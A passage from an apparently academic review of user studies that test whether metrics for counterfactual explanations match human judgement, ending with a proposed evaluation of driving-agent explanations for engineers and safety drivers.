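where $\delta_i$ is 1 for a right answer to question $i$ and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. "Before" and "after" refer to seeing the explanation. Someone who replaces a hesitant wrong answer with a fully confident right one gains 1.2 points. Someone who repeats a wrong answer but raises their confidence in it from 0.4 to 0.8 loses 0.4. The score would therefore have penalised the false confidence that people gained from ACTER's crash explanations.

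### Do computed scores predict human judgement?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare counterfactuals by computed scores such as proximity and sparsity. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people agree with these scores. Twenty people recruited online saw 20 rejected loan applications, each with two alternative changes, either of which would have led to approval. They chose the change with the better proximity score in 63.81% of cases and the sparser change in about 69%.

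Choosing at random would match proximity half the time, so the score has some value. The figure also comes from an unusual set of pairs. Choudhury and colleagues picked only pairs on which ordinary proximity disagreed with a weighted version, so 63.81% may not be the rate for counterfactuals in general. The weighted version is

$$\text{WeightedProx}(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{Range}_i}$$

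where $w_i$ says how hard feature $i$ is to change. Raising an income by a tenth of its range scores 0.1 without weights, and cutting the loan by a fifth of its range scores 0.2. For an applicant who finds income three times as hard to change, the scores become 0.3 and 0.2, and the smaller loan is now the nearer change.

In the pilot, the researchers chose the weights, and people picked the change favoured by those weights only 36.29% of the time. In a second study with 41 people, the researchers estimated each person's weights from 25 earlier choices, and people then picked the change favoured by their own weights 80.2% of the time. People also had limits on the changes they would consider. One person, for example, would not consider raising a credit score above 780, because that would take years of punctual payments.

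Choudhury and colleagues combine these findings in a model called AWP (Acceptability and Weighted Proximity). It discards any counterfactual that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the one with the lowest weighted proximity. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.4%), but the researchers acknowledge that those choices came from the same study they used to build the model. With so few choices, the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 93%.

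*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven computed scores with people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. These were for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels or predict heart disease. The 167 participants rated how accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying the explanations were, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

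Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with the average rating (r = 0.307). This score measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class, not how much people trust it. It accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations, including those for proximity and sparsity, were below 0.1 in size.

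The results also differed between data sets. For mushrooms, four scores, including proximity and sparsity, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease, none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more information for obesity.

However, the direction of these preferences is uncertain, because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers didn't reverse it, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. Either way, the same score can go with better ratings for one decision and worse ratings for another.

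Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average every kind predicted ratings worse than guessing the mean. But each data set had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, enough to reliably detect only large effects. All the counterfactuals came from one method that favours small and realistic changes, so the study could not show how people would rate very bad ones.

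### What carries over to agents

Both studies concern single decisions about a row in a table, such as a loan application or a mushroom, rather than an agent that acts over time. They therefore can't show whether people care about reachability or what happens after the changed action. The loan applicants also judged changes by how hard they would be to make, but a passenger can't move other people's cars. Personal weights for a passenger would have to reflect something else, such as how easy a change is to notice or remember.

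Researchers could use the same method with passengers, showing them pairs of changed traffic scenes and estimating which changes they find easiest to understand. But both studies measured only what people liked. It would be better to fit the weights to how well passengers predict the agent's behavior after seeing each kind of change.

Validity still matters despite both results, because an explanation that misstates when the agent would act differently is wrong however people rate it. But the Space Invaders study showed that valid counterfactuals aren't always the more useful ones.

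### When people would rather hear the cause

A person may not want a counterfactual at all. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated homes and offices. In one, the lights stayed at 70% brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector.

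Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations were clearly more popular overall. People tended to prefer causal explanations when they were short of time, and found them much better worded (an average rating of 4.24, compared with 2.94 for counterfactuals). They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and the explanation told them how. The study was small, the participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and they didn't have to use the explanations to do anything. The homes and offices in the study also followed written rules, so the true cause was easy to state, which it isn't for a neural network.

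If the same is true in cars, a passenger whose car has just braked would rather hear "slowing for the truck" than a counterfactual. The counterfactual might be more welcome after the drive, when the passenger is choosing between a gentle and a fast driving mode.

### Testing one driving explanation with both audiences

Suppose the highway agent that slows down behind the truck has learned to ignore the speed of cars behind it. The explanation is still that it would have moved left if the other car had been 35 metres back. That distance stays the same when the other car is doing 160 km/h instead of 120, although the time to collision falls from 12.6 seconds to 2.5.

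An engineer could use the two answers to find the fault, and a safety driver could use them to learn when to be ready to take over. Finding out whether they do so requires different tests:

| | Engineers | Safety drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair several agents, some of which have no fault | Supervise the agent in a simulator and take over before a dangerous lane change |
| Explanation | Counterfactuals for any scene they choose | Counterfactuals for a set of scenes, studied before the drive |
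| Control | The same code, simulator and time, without counterfactuals | The same scenes and practice, with only a description of what the agent did |
| Main outcome | How well the repaired agent drives in new traffic | Dangerous lane changes missed, and needless takeovers, in new traffic |

The engineers need the simulator in both conditions because they would have it at work. If they can find the fault just as quickly by varying the other car's speed themselves, the counterfactuals add nothing. The agents without a fault show whether the explanations lead engineers to change something that already works.

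For the safety drivers, overall accuracy would be misleading. If 20 of 100 scenes are dangerous, a driver who never takes over is right in 80. Suppose the control group takes over in 12 of the 20 dangerous scenes and 10 of the 80 safe ones. If the drivers with counterfactuals take over in 16 dangerous scenes and still 10 safe ones, they have become better at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. If they take over in 16 dangerous scenes and 30 safe ones, the explanation may only have made them more nervous.

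Non-experts are easy enough to recruit for a controlled comparison. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, then asked them to find the causes of an agent's failures. A third group of safety drivers could get causal sentences instead of counterfactuals, which would test whether the preference seen in the smart homes affects performance.

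Engineers are much harder to recruit in sufficient numbers. If 40% of repairs succeed without counterfactuals and 60% with them, and each engineer attempts one repair, a study needs about 97 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The LangXRL and RLExplorer studies had far fewer developers. Researchers could use fewer engineers if each one repaired several agents with different faults, half with counterfactuals and half without, in an order that varied between engineers.
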